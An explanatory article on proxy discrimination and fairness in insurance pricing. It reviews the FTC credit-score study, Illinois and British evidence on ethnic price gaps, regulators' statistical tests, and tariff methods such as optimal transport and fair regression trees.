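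Nobody knows why credit history predicts car insurance claims. People with low scores may differ in how careful they are or how readily they claim. They may also share cars, so that each car covers more miles, or spend less on maintenance. The FTC was able to test the maintenance explanation. If poor maintenance were the main cause, scores should matter much less for new cars. But drivers with the lowest tenth of scores cost 1.68 times as much in claims as those with the highest tenth among the newest cars, and 1.81 times as much among the oldest, so maintenance explains little of the relationship.

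The reason credit scores predict claims matters for policy, even if it doesn't affect the prediction's accuracy. If scores predict claims because people with low scores drive more, an insurer that measures mileage directly could rely less on credit and might have a smaller racial gap in prices.

### The effect of scores by race

Among African Americans, 26% had scores in the lowest tenth and 3% had scores in the highest tenth. Differences in age, sex and neighbourhood income explained little of this. Controlling for them raised the median African American score from the 23rd percentile to the 27th.

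The FTC then estimated how using scores would change each group's predicted claims. It used predicted claims instead of actual premiums because insurers had probably set most of the premiums in its data without scores.

| Group | Median score (percentile) | Change in predicted claims from using scores | Same change without the proxy effect | Claims as a share of premiums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 23rd | +10% | +8.9% | 80% |
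| Hispanic | 32nd | +4.2% | +3.5% | 81% |
| Non-Hispanic white | 54th | −1.6% | −1.4% | 62% |
| Asian | 52nd | −4.9% | −4.8% | 67% |

To isolate the proxy effect, the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to its model of claims. It then predicted everyone's claims again, using the effect of scores from this larger model but leaving out the race terms. Colorado's draft test uses the same coefficient comparison, but the FTC applied it to claims and so avoided the main fault of a test that uses premiums.

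The proxy effect was about a ninth of the increase for African Americans and a sixth for Hispanics. The rest came from the relationship between scores and claims within each group. For example, African Americans with low scores claimed more than those with high scores. Scores could still be a proxy for something the FTC didn't measure, such as miles driven, but they were not mainly a proxy for race.

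The proxy effect also depended on the type of cover. The FTC found none for damage to other people's property, where African Americans and white drivers had similar costs. For injuries to other people, costs were 48% higher for African Americans than for white drivers with the same measured characteristics (excluding scores). Adding race to the model for injuries reduced the ratio of costs in the lowest tenth of scores to costs in the highest from 2.20 to 2.10.

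The largest reduction, from 1.95 to 1.74, was for comprehensive cover, which pays for theft, vandalism and weather damage. The FTC advised caution about this figure because the measure of local risk it used was based on accidents and was a poor guide to theft. Race may therefore have captured differences between neighbourhoods that a better measure would have picked up.

Like credit, the FTC's measure of local risk had a proxy effect. It raised predicted claims for Hispanics by 3.3%, and by 2.2% once the model included race and income, so a third of the increase was a proxy effect. For African Americans, the increase fell from 5.4% to 4.7%. A regulator worried about proxies would therefore have as much reason to examine territory as credit.

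Lindholm and colleagues also found that proxy effects made up a small part of the gap between ethnic groups in their motor portfolio, although they examined a whole tariff and the FTC examined one factor at a time.

### Credit scores and the two fairness criteria

The last column of the table shows that insurers paid out 80 cents in claims for every dollar of premium from African Americans, and 62 cents for every dollar from white customers. By the standard of group calibration, African Americans were therefore paying too little relative to white customers. If premiums had then changed exactly as the FTC predicted, the payouts would have become about 73 and 63 cents per dollar. This rough calculation overstates the change, because some insurers were already using scores, but the gap would clearly have narrowed.

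Using credit scores therefore brought each group's average premium closer to its losses but widened the gap between the groups' average premiums. Banning them would move prices closer to independence and further from group calibration, so people who accept every number in the study could still disagree about a ban, depending on which criterion they want to meet.

The FTC also looked for a score that would predict claims as well while differing less between groups. It built a baseline score from 180 credit variables without using race. It then tried building the score with controls for race, ethnicity and income, building it from white customers' data alone, and giving less weight to the variables that differed most between groups. None of these methods narrowed the gap while still predicting risk effectively. The agency concluded that no such score was readily available, though one might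 exist. This is useful evidence on whether insurers have a less discriminatory alternative, but the search covered only ways of using credit data, so it doesn't show whether insurers could replace credit with something else.

### Objections and later rules

The commissioners approved the report four to one. Pamela Jones Harbour dissented because she distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set", according to insideARM. The policies came from a database that insurers' trade associations had commissioned for an earlier study. The associations' role doesn't show that the data were wrong. The FTC also found broadly similar patterns in a separate database of claims, although the link with scores was weaker for some types of cover in later months.

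In a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center accused the FTC of playing down its findings on race and stressing the predictive value of scores. The FTC's announcement of the study (FTC, 2007) did acknowledge that scores probably made African Americans and Hispanics pay relatively more. The disagreement was partly about which number mattered. The small proxy effect is good evidence against the charge that scores merely stand in for race, but it doesn't address objections to the whole 10%.

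California, Hawaii and Massachusetts already kept credit out of car premiums in 2007. Colorado has since brought credit scores under its law on external data. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) treats the FTC's method as a precedent for Colorado's draft test, which left out the claims data.

The FTC's estimates are based on policies from 2000 and 2001. Insurers have since gained far more data about their customers, so the proxy effect could be much larger or smaller today.

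### Quotes from Illinois

The second measurement compares prices by location, with credit held constant. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica, working with Consumer Reports, published an analysis of car insurance quotes and concluded that drivers in minority neighbourhoods paid more than drivers in white areas with the same risk. Huang and Hooker re-analysed the Illinois data, which cover 34 insurers and 923 zip codes.

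Every quote was for liability cover for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drove a 2016 Toyota Camry. Only her address changed, so a difference between two quotes from the same insurer can't come from her credit or driving record.

In 104 of the zip codes, at least half of the residents were not white. The average quote there was $482, which was 35.5% higher than the $356 average elsewhere. Average claims per insured vehicle were only 11.6% higher, according to the state insurance department. If premiums rose in proportion to claims, risk would account for about $41 of the $126 gap, leaving $85.

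Huang and Hooker made a more careful comparison for each insurer. They tested conditional demographic parity, accepting two factors as legitimate: the state's measure of risk and whether the zip code was in Chicago. They used a regression that compares average prices, which is weaker than requiring equal distributions:

log(premium) = constant + β × minority + γ × log(risk) + ψ × Chicago.

Here "minority" is 1 for a majority-minority zip code and 0 for any other, so β measures the remaining gap. It was positive for all 34 insurers, ranging from about 9% higher prices in majority-minority zip codes at Garrison to 43% higher at Metropolitan Property and Casualty. At the overall average premium of $370, that is between $34 and $158 a year.

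With the Chicago term included, the gap leaves out any extra amount an insurer charges for living in the city, whether or not claims there justify it. A regulator who didn't accept that would leave the term out and might find a different gap.

### Why ordinary standard errors fail

A standard error indicates how much an estimate might have differed with another sample. The usual formula for it assumes that each observation equals the model's prediction plus random noise, and that the noise has the same spread everywhere. But an insurer's price contains no random noise, because the same customer at the same address gets the same quote every time. Quotes differ from the regression's predictions because the insurer's pricing formula is more complicated than the regression. These differences may be much larger in some kinds of area than in others.

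Suppose an insurer quotes $350 in half of 90 white zip codes and $370 in the other half. In ten minority zip codes, it quotes $400 in half and $500 in the other half. The average quote is $90 higher in the minority zip codes. The standard error of that gap is about $16, and most of the uncertainty comes from having only ten minority zip codes with widely spread prices. The ordinary formula gives about $6 because it averages the variation over all 100 zip codes.

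The ordinary formula can also be wrong in the other direction. If the white zip codes were at $310 and $410 and the minority ones at $440 and $460, the gap would still be $90, but the formula would give $16 when the correct figure is $6. An auditor therefore can't fix the problem by adding a safety margin.

Huang and Hooker's remedy is a "sandwich" estimator, which uses the size of each observation's residual instead of one average for all observations. In the Illinois data, it raised the standard error of the racial gap by 78% for one insurer and lowered it by 31% for another. The technique is old, and economists already use it when the spread of residuals is uneven. All 34 of the insurers' gaps were large enough to be statistically significant under either formula.

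### The test for proxy discrimination

The correction mattered far more in the second test, which compares the coefficient on risk with and without the minority variable. The usual practice, according to Huang and Hooker, treats the two coefficients as independent and adds their variances. But both come from the same quotes, so they rise and fall together. The variance of the difference between two estimates a and b is

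Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b),

and leaving out the last term makes the difference look far more uncertain than it is. Including it reduced the standard error by 92% on average. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, adding the minority variable changed the risk coefficient by 12.5%. This change was 1.3 standard errors under the old formula and 15.7 under the new one.

The change was not significant for any insurer under the old formula, but it was significant for all 34 under the new one. Huang and Hooker flagged an insurer for proxy discrimination only if the coefficient also changed by more than 10%, a threshold they chose themselves. Sixteen insurers exceeded it, including Allstate Indemnity, three Geico companies and two in the USAA group.

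These flags are weaker evidence of proxy discrimination than they seem. The variable tested was the state's measure of risk, which was the only suitable variable in the public data, but no insurer is known to use it in its tariff. The test also uses data on premiums but not claims, so it has the same weakness as Colorado's test.

It also doesn't add much to the first test. Under the formula for coefficient shifts, the change in the risk coefficient equals the racial gap β multiplied by a number that depends only on how risk and race are related across zip codes. Every insurer quoted for the same 923 zip codes, so that number is the same for all of them, about 0.09 judging by the published results. All 34 insurers had a significant racial gap, so we would expect all 34 to have a significant shift, as they did.

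The 10% rule can flag an insurer with a smaller price gap than one it doesn't flag. USAA Casualty charged 9.5% more in majority-minority zip codes, one of the smallest gaps, but was flagged because its risk coefficient changed by 11.5%. Metropolitan Group charged 32% more but was not flagged, because its coefficient changed by 9.3%. The rule measures the change relative to how steeply an insurer's quotes rise with the state's risk figure, and USAA Casualty's quotes hardly rise with it.

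### What equivalence testing changes

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no gap and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. The result therefore depends heavily on sample size, as in Colorado's draft test. Huang and Hooker instead use equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to show that a new version of a drug acts closely enough like the original.

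The test starts from the assumption that the gap is too large. With δ as the largest gap the regulator will tolerate, the hypotheses are

H₀: |gap| ≥ δ and H₁: |gap| < δ.

At the usual 5% significance level, an insurer passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for its gap lies between −δ and +δ. It fails if the whole interval lies outside that range. If the interval crosses a limit, the verdict is "insufficient information", and the auditor has to collect more data.

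Suppose the limit is $18.51, or 5% of the average Illinois premium. An insurer with a gap of $5 and a standard error of $1 would fail an ordinary significance test but pass this one, because its interval, about $3 to $7, is within the limit. The small life insurer in the Colorado example, with its ten-point gap in approvals, would no longer pass just because it is small. Its interval would run from about −5 to 25 percentage points, too wide to show that the gap is within five points.

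The main change is that the burden of proof falls on the insurer, which has to show that its prices are close enough to equal. This seems reasonable, since the insurer controls the tariff and holds most of the data. This approach also lets an insurer with fair prices prove that they are fair, whereas an ordinary test could only fail to find a problem with them.

All 34 Illinois insurers failed the test. Huang and Hooker required each insurer to meet both the $18.51 (5%) limit and a price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25, a range taken from a standard in American employment law. The second limit is redundant because any insurer that meets the first also meets the second. Under the second limit alone, 17 of the 34 would have passed. With a limit of 10%, or $37, the result for Garrison would have been "insufficient information", because the interval around its estimated $34 gap runs from about $28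 to $39, which includes $37. The method makes the regulator state a tolerance openly but can't determine what it should be.

### The industry's objection and the limits of zip codes

The insurance industry replied to ProPublica that the state's average claims figure is a poor substitute for each insurer's own model of risk. The figure covers 2012 to 2014, while the quotes are from 2017, and one insurer's customers in an area may differ from other insurers'.

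This objection is fair when judging a single company, but it is less convincing as an explanation for all 34, because the state's figure is an average across insurers. If some insurers have unusually costly customers in minority zip codes, others should have unusually low-cost ones, and their gaps should differ in direction.

A better version of the objection is that the quotes are for the same schoolteacher everywhere, while the state's figure reflects whoever lives in each zip code and the cover they buy. If people in minority zip codes buy policies with lower limits, insurers pay less per claim there, and the figure understates what the schoolteacher would cost them. The FTC's data give this some support, since Hispanic and Asian customers had lower liability limits on average. Such a bias would affect every insurer in the same way. Other differences, such as more drivers with poor credit,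 could offset it, so its net effect is unknown.

Huang and Hooker use the data to illustrate their method, not to prove intent. Each quote applies to everyone in a zip code, so white drivers in majority-minority areas pay the higher price too. The data can't be used to compare how insurers treat two drivers on the same street. The Illinois evidence shows a large price difference between areas that the available measure of risk doesn't explain. It is not known how much of the difference better data would explain.

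### Citizens Advice and the "ethnicity penalty"

In March 2022 the charity Citizens Advice reported a similar pattern in England and called it an ethnicity penalty. Among 18,000 people who came to it for help with debt in 2021, people of colour paid £250 a year more for car insurance than white people, after allowing for sex, age and income. Researchers also requested 649 quotes for six imaginary customers in eight postcodes. In postcodes where most residents were people of colour, quotes were at least £280 higher than in the postcode with the largest share of white residents.

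The first comparison had no information about claims, cars or location, so it can't separate a penalty from a difference in risk. The quotes kept the driver and car largely constant but covered only eight areas. Citizens Advice found that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density couldn't account for the difference, but almost any pattern would be hard to establish with four factors and so few areas. The charity called the research exploratory in *Discriminatory pricing*.

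It nevertheless estimated a national cost of at least £213 million a year by assuming that the pattern in the eight postcodes held across England. On that assumption, 26% of people of colour lived in affected areas, compared with 2% of white people.

The insurers replied that they don't use ethnicity. James Dalton of the Association of British Insurers told Insurance Times that prices reflect individual risk and that members comply with the Equality Act. The association also pointed out, in Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance ethnicity penalty*, that the research couldn't identify what caused the trend.

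The second point was right. The first addresses direct discrimination, which wasn't the main complaint. Citizens Advice argued in *People of colour still paying £250 more on car insurance per year* that pricing could amount to indirect discrimination even if insurers never recorded ethnicity. To defend such pricing, insurers would have to show that their factors were a proportionate way of pricing risk, so the dispute again depended on claims data that only they and the regulator could see.

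Two further studies confirmed the gap but did not explain it. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking unit, collected quotes for the same driver at 6,000 addresses. According to Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*, prices were a third higher in some of the areas with the largest ethnic minority populations, and the BBC took crime and accidents into account. In 2024 Citizens Advice repeated its survey with 20,495 people who had sought debt advice and put the difference at £307, again without claims data.

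### The British regulator's findings

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, had the missing data and published its analysis in December 2025 (Croucher, 2025, *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates*). *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by FCA researchers Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, covers 6.1 million policies from 2019 to early 2024. The data came from insurers with 57% of the market and included the premium and the insurer's own estimate of expected claims.

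The data didn't include customers' ethnicity, so the researchers used the census to find the share of minority residents in each customer's neighbourhood of 1,000 to 3,000 people. They compared premiums for policies with similar expected claims and also allowed for age, type of policy, how long the customer had held it, and whether the area was urban.

| Area | Minority share | Average premium | Unexplained |
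|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

The "unexplained" column compares each area's average premium with the model's estimate for a similar area where everybody is white. In Luton, the raw difference was almost £300, so expected claims and the other controls explained over 90% of it.

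The regression coefficients suggest a somewhat larger remainder. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, in *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England*, report that moving from a neighbourhood with no minority residents to one with only minority residents raised the premium by about 18% for the same expected claims. Applying this to Luton's 43% would leave around £46 of the £300 unexplained, instead of £28.

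Graeme Reynolds, an FCA director, admitted that the regulator didn't know what caused the remainder and probably couldn't find out. In *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, Reynolds suggests that insurers may set prices using factors that their estimates of expected claims leave out, such as motoring convictions, or may add a margin where they are less sure of the risk. The way they allocate fixed costs could also contribute.

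#### Proxy effects inside expected claims

The FCA's method can't detect bias in insurers' estimates of risk, because it uses those estimates as its measure of risk. Suppose an insurer's model overestimates the cost of some factor because that factor is correlated with ethnicity. The overestimate raises both expected claims and the premium, so the regression counts it as risk. The unexplained remainder therefore includes only differences that arise after the insurer has estimated claims. The FTC could look for proxy effects in the claims themselves because it had individual data on race.

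Barakov and colleagues compared expected claims with what insurers actually paid. The difference in pounds was roughly the same in most areas, whatever their ethnic mix, and as a percentage of expected claims it fell as the minority share rose. So insurers don't seem to have exaggerated the overall cost of minority areas. When the researchers dropped policies with no recorded payment, actual claims rose faster with the minority share than expected claims did. But actual claims were missing or recorded as zero for 53% of policies, and the researchers often couldn't tell which zeros were genuine.

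This comparison is a rough check of group calibration. An insurer can avoid overcharging a group as a whole and still discriminate by proxy, as with the unaware mileage tariff. The British results are strong evidence that the price difference between areas mostly follows differences in claims, but the size of any proxy effect is unknown.

The FCA's findings also don't directly contradict Citizens Advice's £307 figure. Citizens Advice compared individuals who had sought help with debt, while the FCA compared neighbourhoods across most of the market. The FCA's data would largely miss any difference in what minority and white drivers on the same street pay. Areas with many minority residents were also underrepresented in its sample.

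Reynolds concluded that reducing premiums in these areas would require reducing the cost of claims, through action by the government and others as well as insurers. In a July 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026), Citizens Advice said it was disappointed that nobody had explored ways to support people who face higher insurance costs. It had proposed vouchers to help low-income households pay for car insurance, but neither of the official groups considering the issue adopted the idea. Vouchers could help poorer drivers while leaving premiums tied to risk, but they would not help better-off minority drivers who pay more because of where they live.

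## A motor tariff built to satisfy independence

The insurers in the Illinois and British studies weren't trying to satisfy independence, so their prices can't show what would be lost by doing so. Researchers have built tariffs to satisfy independence, using real and simulated data. Some use the protected attribute to correct each customer's price. Others leave it out of the price and lose rating information linked to it.

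### Averaging prices by rank

The standard correction uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about reshaping one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. In the version that Lindholm and colleagues describe, the insurer takes four steps:

1. It calculates the most accurate price for each customer, using the protected attribute.
2. It ranks the customers within each group by that price.
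3. For each customer, it looks up the price at the same rank in every group.
4. It charges the average of those prices, weighted by each group's share of customers.

Someone at the 60th percentile of one group then pays the same as someone at the 60th percentile of any other, so the price distributions match. As a formula, a customer in group d whose most accurate price is μ pays

Σ P(D = g) × F_g⁻¹(F_d(μ)), summed over the groups g.

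F_d(μ) is the customer's rank, meaning the share of group d with a price of μ or less. F_g⁻¹ gives the price at that rank in group g. If prices vary continuously, no other price that satisfies independence has a smaller mean squared error.

In the original mileage example, the most accurate price is $300 for light drivers and $600 for heavy ones. Light drivers fill the lowest 80% of ranks in A but only the lowest 40% in B.

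| Rank within the group | Price in A | Price in B | New price in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 40% | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Next 40% | $300 | $600 | $450 |
| Top 20% | $600 | $600 | $600 |

The result is the three-price scheme described earlier, in which both groups average $420.

The middle price depends on the mix of customers. If B made up a tenth of them, the middle price would be 0.9 × $300 + 0.1 × $600, or $330. A heavy driver from B in the middle ranks would pay $450 at one insurer and $330 at another, although the driver would cost either insurer $600.

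### Who pays for the correction

| Drivers | Number | Expected loss | Price after the correction | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low mileage | 800 | $300 | 400 pay $300, 400 pay $450 | $375 |
| A, high mileage | 200 | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| B, low mileage | 400 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| B, high mileage | 600 | $600 | 400 pay $450, 200 pay $600 | $500 |

This tariff stays much closer to cost than the flat price does. A flat $420 moves $144,000 from light drivers to heavy ones. The transport tariff moves $60,000, the smallest transfer that can make the two averages equal. The money comes from 400 light drivers in A, who each pay $150 too much, and goes to 400 heavy drivers in B. The mean squared difference between price and expected loss is 9,000, compared with 21,600 for the flat price. Light drivers in B, whom the flat price overcharges by $120, pay exactly their expected loss.

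But drivers with the same mileage now pay different prices because of their group. A light driver pays $75 more on average in A than in B, and a heavy driver pays $100 more. Light drivers in A also pay different prices from one another, because they all have the same expected loss and the insurer has to choose at random who pays more.

An insurer might try to avoid the lottery by charging every light driver in A $375 and every heavy driver in B $500. Both groups would still pay $420 on average, but independence would fail completely because no driver in A would pay the same price as any driver in B.

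The lottery mostly disappears in a tariff with many factors, where few customers tie, but drivers with the same expected loss still pay different prices depending on their group. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, with expected losses spread evenly between $200 and $500 in A and between $300 and $700 in B. After the correction, prices in both groups run from $250 to $600. A driver with an expected loss of $380 would pay $460 in A, where that loss is at the 60th percentile, and $320 in B, where it is at the 20th.

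An insurer could also make only part of the correction. If it charged everyone the midpoint between the risk-based and transport prices in the mileage example, the groups would average $390 and $450. That halves the original $120 gap, and the mean squared difference from cost is 2,250, a quarter of the figure for closing the gap fully. The first reductions in a gap therefore add the least to this difference, which is a reason to consider a limit on the gap before demanding full independence.

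### Correcting the factors instead of the price

An insurer can apply the same idea earlier, to the rating factors. Lindholm and colleagues test this in their simulated health portfolio, where the average age is 35 for women and 45 for men. Adding five years to every woman's age and subtracting five from every man's gives both sexes the same age distribution. A woman of 35 and a man of 45 then both count as 40 and pay the same premium.

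The mean squared error is 163 for a tariff based on adjusted ages and 153 for one that adjusts the final prices, compared with 197 when the insurer leaves gender out. Both adjustments are more accurate because they use gender. In this portfolio, costs rise by one unit with each year of age and men cost 10 units less than women, so the age adjustment happens to match people with similar costs.

That match is a coincidence. When the researchers swapped the average ages, so that women averaged 45 and men 35, the adjusted-age tariff's error rose to 291, while the error from leaving gender out stayed at 197. The insurer chooses the adjustment without looking at claims, so the adjustment may make the predictions better or worse.

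Adjusting the final prices has a different drawback. In this portfolio, women of 30 and women of 50 both have expected costs of 50, the younger women because they may become pregnant and the older women because of their age. They therefore have the same rank and get the same discount. Wanting men to share the cost of pregnancy would not justify the discount for women of 50. Lindholm and colleagues expect customers and policymakers to find such prices hard to understand.

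A simpler correction is the orthogonal model, one of several that Boonen and colleagues compare. For each rating factor, the insurer subtracts the average for the customer's group and bases the premium on the difference. In the mileage example, the share of heavy drivers is 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B. If light driving counts as 0 and heavy driving as 1, the adjusted values for light and heavy drivers are −0.2 and 0.8 in A, and −0.6 and 0.4 in B. A straight-line model fitted to these values charges light and heavy drivers $360 and $660 in A, and $240 and $540 in B. The average premium is the same in both groups, but no premium appears in both distributions.

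A more flexible model could undo even the equal averages. Each of the four adjusted values belongs to one kind of driver in one group, so the model could learn the expected loss for each value and return to the original $300 and $600.

### Dropping information or using the group

If mileage is the only rating factor, an insurer can satisfy independence by ignoring mileage or by using the protected attribute in the price. With more factors, it may also find combinations that predict claims and are unrelated to the protected attribute. But the more closely that attribute is linked to the factors that predict claims, the less useful these combinations are for predicting risk. The insurer then has to accept a cruder tariff or use the protected attribute in the price.

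Zhang and colleagues propose requiring the lowest premium among people with the same permitted factors to be at least a fraction α of the highest. The transport tariff charges light drivers either $300 or $450, so it meets this requirement only if α is two-thirds or less. If α is 1, everyone with the same mileage pays the same, and only the flat price also satisfies independence.

Laws against direct discrimination are usually a bigger obstacle than the loss of accuracy. If A and B were women and men, EU sex discrimination law would forbid the insurer to charge two otherwise identical customers $450 and $300. If they were racial groups, an American insurer would be intentionally using race to set prices. Lindholm and colleagues call it paradoxical to remove proxy discrimination by introducing direct discrimination, since people usually worry about proxies because insurers are not allowed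 to use the attribute itself.

Defenders of the correction can reply that it uses group membership to remove a disadvantage, whereas discrimination laws exist to stop insurers from imposing one. The argument is serious when the difference in risk factors results from injustice. If housing discrimination has pushed B's drivers further from their jobs, they pay higher premiums for it every year under a tariff that ignores group. Lindholm and colleagues oppose a general requirement of independence, but they consider adjusted factors a valuable option when an insurer is troubled by the extent and source of a price gap.

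The reply doesn't answer the complaint of an individual light driver in A, who pays $150 too much for a disadvantage the driver may have done nothing to cause. A court would probably side with this driver under the reasoning in *Manhart*, which protected individual women from a charge based on a true generalization about women. The correction also gives nothing to B's light drivers, who may have suffered from the same housing discrimination and moved closer to work at their own expense.

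An adjustment that depends on group can sometimes be justified without appealing to past injustice. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of waist-to-hip ratio, which EU guidance mentions as useful in health underwriting. The same ratio means something different for a man's health than for a woman's, so an insurer has a medical reason to interpret it differently by sex. But optimal transport adjusts the ratio so that its distribution is the same for both sexes, which may not be the medically correct adjustment.

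To price a new customer with the orthogonal model, the insurer has to know the customer's gender, because the formula subtracts the average for that gender. A man and a woman with identical factors can therefore get different prices. The formula doesn't support Boonen and colleagues' suggestion that the model avoids the legal problem because it uses gender only to prepare the data and then produces "gender-free predictions at deployment".

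A transport tariff is also difficult to use in practice because the insurer needs to know the customer's race for every quote. An insurer can build a discrimination-free price from past data and then quote for new customers without asking about race. To use a transport tariff, insurers that don't record race would have to estimate it from names and addresses, and some customers would pay more because of a wrong guess.

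### Trees with the same mix of men and women in every class

In *DPTree and DPForest*, Simon, Denuit and Trufin (2025) achieve independence, or come close to it, without using gender to set anyone's price. They start from a regression tree, a model that sorts customers into classes through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver is over 30. At each step, an ordinary tree splits customers by the question that most improves its predictions of claims. Everyone in the same class pays that class's average.

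DPTree adds the restriction that every question must leave the same proportion of men on both sides as in the whole portfolio. Every class then has the same mix of men and women, so a person's price gives no information about their gender. The insurer needs to know its past customers' genders to build the tree, but it can price a new customer without knowing theirs.

In the mileage example, B makes up half the drivers. Splitting by mileage would produce one class that is one-third B and another that is three-quarters B, so DPTree rejects the split. There are no other splits to try, so everyone pays $420.

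With more factors, a strict rule may still exclude many useful questions, so the researchers allow a margin. If half the customers are men, a margin of 5% accepts any class with 47.5% to 52.5% men.

#### Why a forest may fail where its trees succeed

A small change in the data can greatly change a single tree, so DPForest averages the predictions of many trees, 1,000 in this study. Each tree is built from a random sample of policies, with a random selection of factors available at each step.

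Averaging trees with perfectly balanced classes guarantees that the forest charges men and women the same price on average, but not that their prices have the same distribution. Suppose half of each sex drives a powerful car and half of each sex lives in a city. One tree charges $500 for a powerful car and $400 for any other, and a second charges $500 in the city and $400 elsewhere. Each tree satisfies independence. But if the men with powerful cars all live in the city, and the women with powerful cars all live outside it, the average of the two trees charges men either $400 or $500 and charges every woman $450.

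#### Results for Belgian drivers

The test used 234,178 Belgian motor liability policies, each observed for one year, with 14 rating factors besides gender. Men's cars were worth about a fifth more than women's on average and were more powerful. Two-thirds of the men drove diesel cars, compared with half of the women. The models predict the number of claims, not their cost.

The table shows how much of the unrestricted forest's advantage over a flat price each method loses, measured on policies the researchers had set aside. It also shows a test statistic for the difference between men's and women's predictions. A value above 1.358 counts as a failure.

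| Method | Share of advantage lost | Test statistic | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest without gender, unrestricted | 0% | 7.09 | Fails |
| Discrimination-free price | −5.7% | 6.43 | Fails |
| Optimal transport | 2.2% | 2.21 | Fails |
| DPForest, 1% margin | 39.5% | 1.74 | Fails |
| DPForest, 3% margin | 25.6% | 2.56 | Fails |
| DPForest, 5% margin | 16.1% | 1.06 | Passes |
| DPForest, 6% margin | 13.0% | 1.68 | Fails |

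Simon and colleagues describe the 16.1% as an increase in prediction error, which makes the loss sound much larger than it is. The error, measured by Poisson deviance, rose by only 0.1%. But even a flat price would have raised it by only 0.7%, because whether someone has an accident in a given year is mostly luck. The share of the advantage lost is therefore more informative.

Passing the test is weaker evidence of independence than it sounds. The researchers chose the 5% margin because it passed on these policies, so another sample might give a different result. A 4% margin also passed, but stricter margins failed. Simon and colleagues attribute those failures to other settings that changed along with the margin, and averaging the trees may also have contributed. Like any ordinary significance test, this one can't prove that the distributions are equal.

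Optimal transport's failure looks less serious in percentage points. With about 47,000 policies in the test, a statistic of 2.21 means that the share of men priced below any given amount differs from the share of women by at most about two percentage points. The maximum difference is about seven points for the unrestricted forest and one for DPForest. Optimal transport removes most of the difference and loses far less accuracy than DPForest, but it has to use gender to set each price. An insurer not allowed to use gender this way would have to decide whether reducing the difference from seven points to one justifies losing a sixth of its model's advantage.

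Most customers' predictions changed little under DPForest. Most of those whose predictions rose were women, and most of those whose predictions fell were men. Optimal transport raised women's predictions and lowered men's more uniformly. Making predictions independent of sex would therefore raise many women's premiums in this portfolio, so the argument about removing a group's disadvantage would have to be made on behalf of men here.

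Simon and colleagues also answer Baumann and Loi, who rejected independence on the assumption that low risks shouldn't subsidise high risks. A ban on pricing by sex already creates such a subsidy, so Simon and colleagues argue that independence can be a suitable aim where the law requires equal treatment despite different risks. Their argument is correct but incomplete, because a legislator who wants men and women to share the costs that arise from sex itself may still want owners of powerful cars to pay higher premiums for that power.

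### Accuracy against three kinds of fairness

Fairness criteria other than independence can also reduce accuracy, and the criteria conflict with each other. Boonen and colleagues compared seven models on 100,000 motor policies, using XGBoost, a machine learning method. They measured group fairness by the ratio of women's average premium to men's, where 1 is best.

They measured individual fairness by how sharply premiums change between customers with nearly identical factors, where lower is better. For counterfactual fairness, they estimated how much a customer's premium differs from that of similar customers of the other sex. A score of 0 is best, and a negative score means women pay less.

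| Model | Prediction error | Group | Individual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All information, including sex | 459.1 | 0.743 | 1,398 | −20.0 |
| Sex left out | 462.4 | 0.892 | 1,400 | 1.1 |
| Discrimination-free | 461.3 | 0.885 | 1,363 | 1.3 |
| Optimal transport | 461.3 | 0.889 | 1,368 | 4.8 |
| Orthogonal | 465.8 | 0.946 | 1,391 | −6.2 |
| Synthetic control | 462.9 | 0.886 | 1,316 | 0.1 |
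| Combined | 462.7 | 0.936 | 1,272 | −1.0 |

The synthetic control model changes the claims data before fitting. It averages each customer's claim with an estimate of what a similar customer of the other sex would have claimed. This nearly eliminates the price difference between similar men and women but leaves women's average premium 11% below men's. The orthogonal model halves that gap, but it produces noticeably different prices for similar men and women and has the largest prediction error.

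The result for optimal transport is odd, because if the price distributions match, the ratio of averages must be 1, yet the model scored 0.889. Boonen and colleagues attribute this to the model's continued reliance on proxies, but that can't be the reason, because optimal transport equalises the final prices whatever produced them. The score probably reflects how they estimated or tested the correction, so it isn't good evidence that the method fails.

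The combined model uses a neural network to blend the orthogonal and synthetic control models. A search algorithm finds many blends that cannot improve on one criterion without getting worse on another. The researchers choose among them by weighting accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness at 30% each and counterfactual fairness at 10%. The chosen blend raises the prediction error by 0.8% compared with using all the information. This outcome depends on the weights, which the data do not determine.

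With XGBoost, the search also repeatedly found a solution that scored almost perfectly on all three kinds of fairness but very badly on accuracy. Boonen and colleagues think this model charged every customer the same price. Prioritizing these fairness measures strongly enough can therefore lead to a flat price, even with a sophisticated algorithm.

### From a fair cost model to market prices

These tariffs all estimate cost, and the insurer later sets the price that customers pay. Boonen and colleagues leave competition and customer loyalty out of their analysis. For the later stages, such as modelling demand and optimising prices, they refer readers to *Welfare Implications of Fairness Regulations in Insurance Cost Modeling* (2025), by Shimao, Huang and Khern-am-nuai.

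The way an insurer adds its margin can undo the correction. Suppose it starts from the transport tariff, under which both groups average $420, then adds $20 for customers who compare quotes and $60 for those who don't. If three-quarters of A's drivers compare quotes but only a quarter of B's do, A's average rises to $450 and B's to $470. The prices no longer satisfy independence, even though the cost model still does. Lindholm and colleagues object to this kind of pricing whatever view of fairness one takes, because it charges people with the same risk different amounts.

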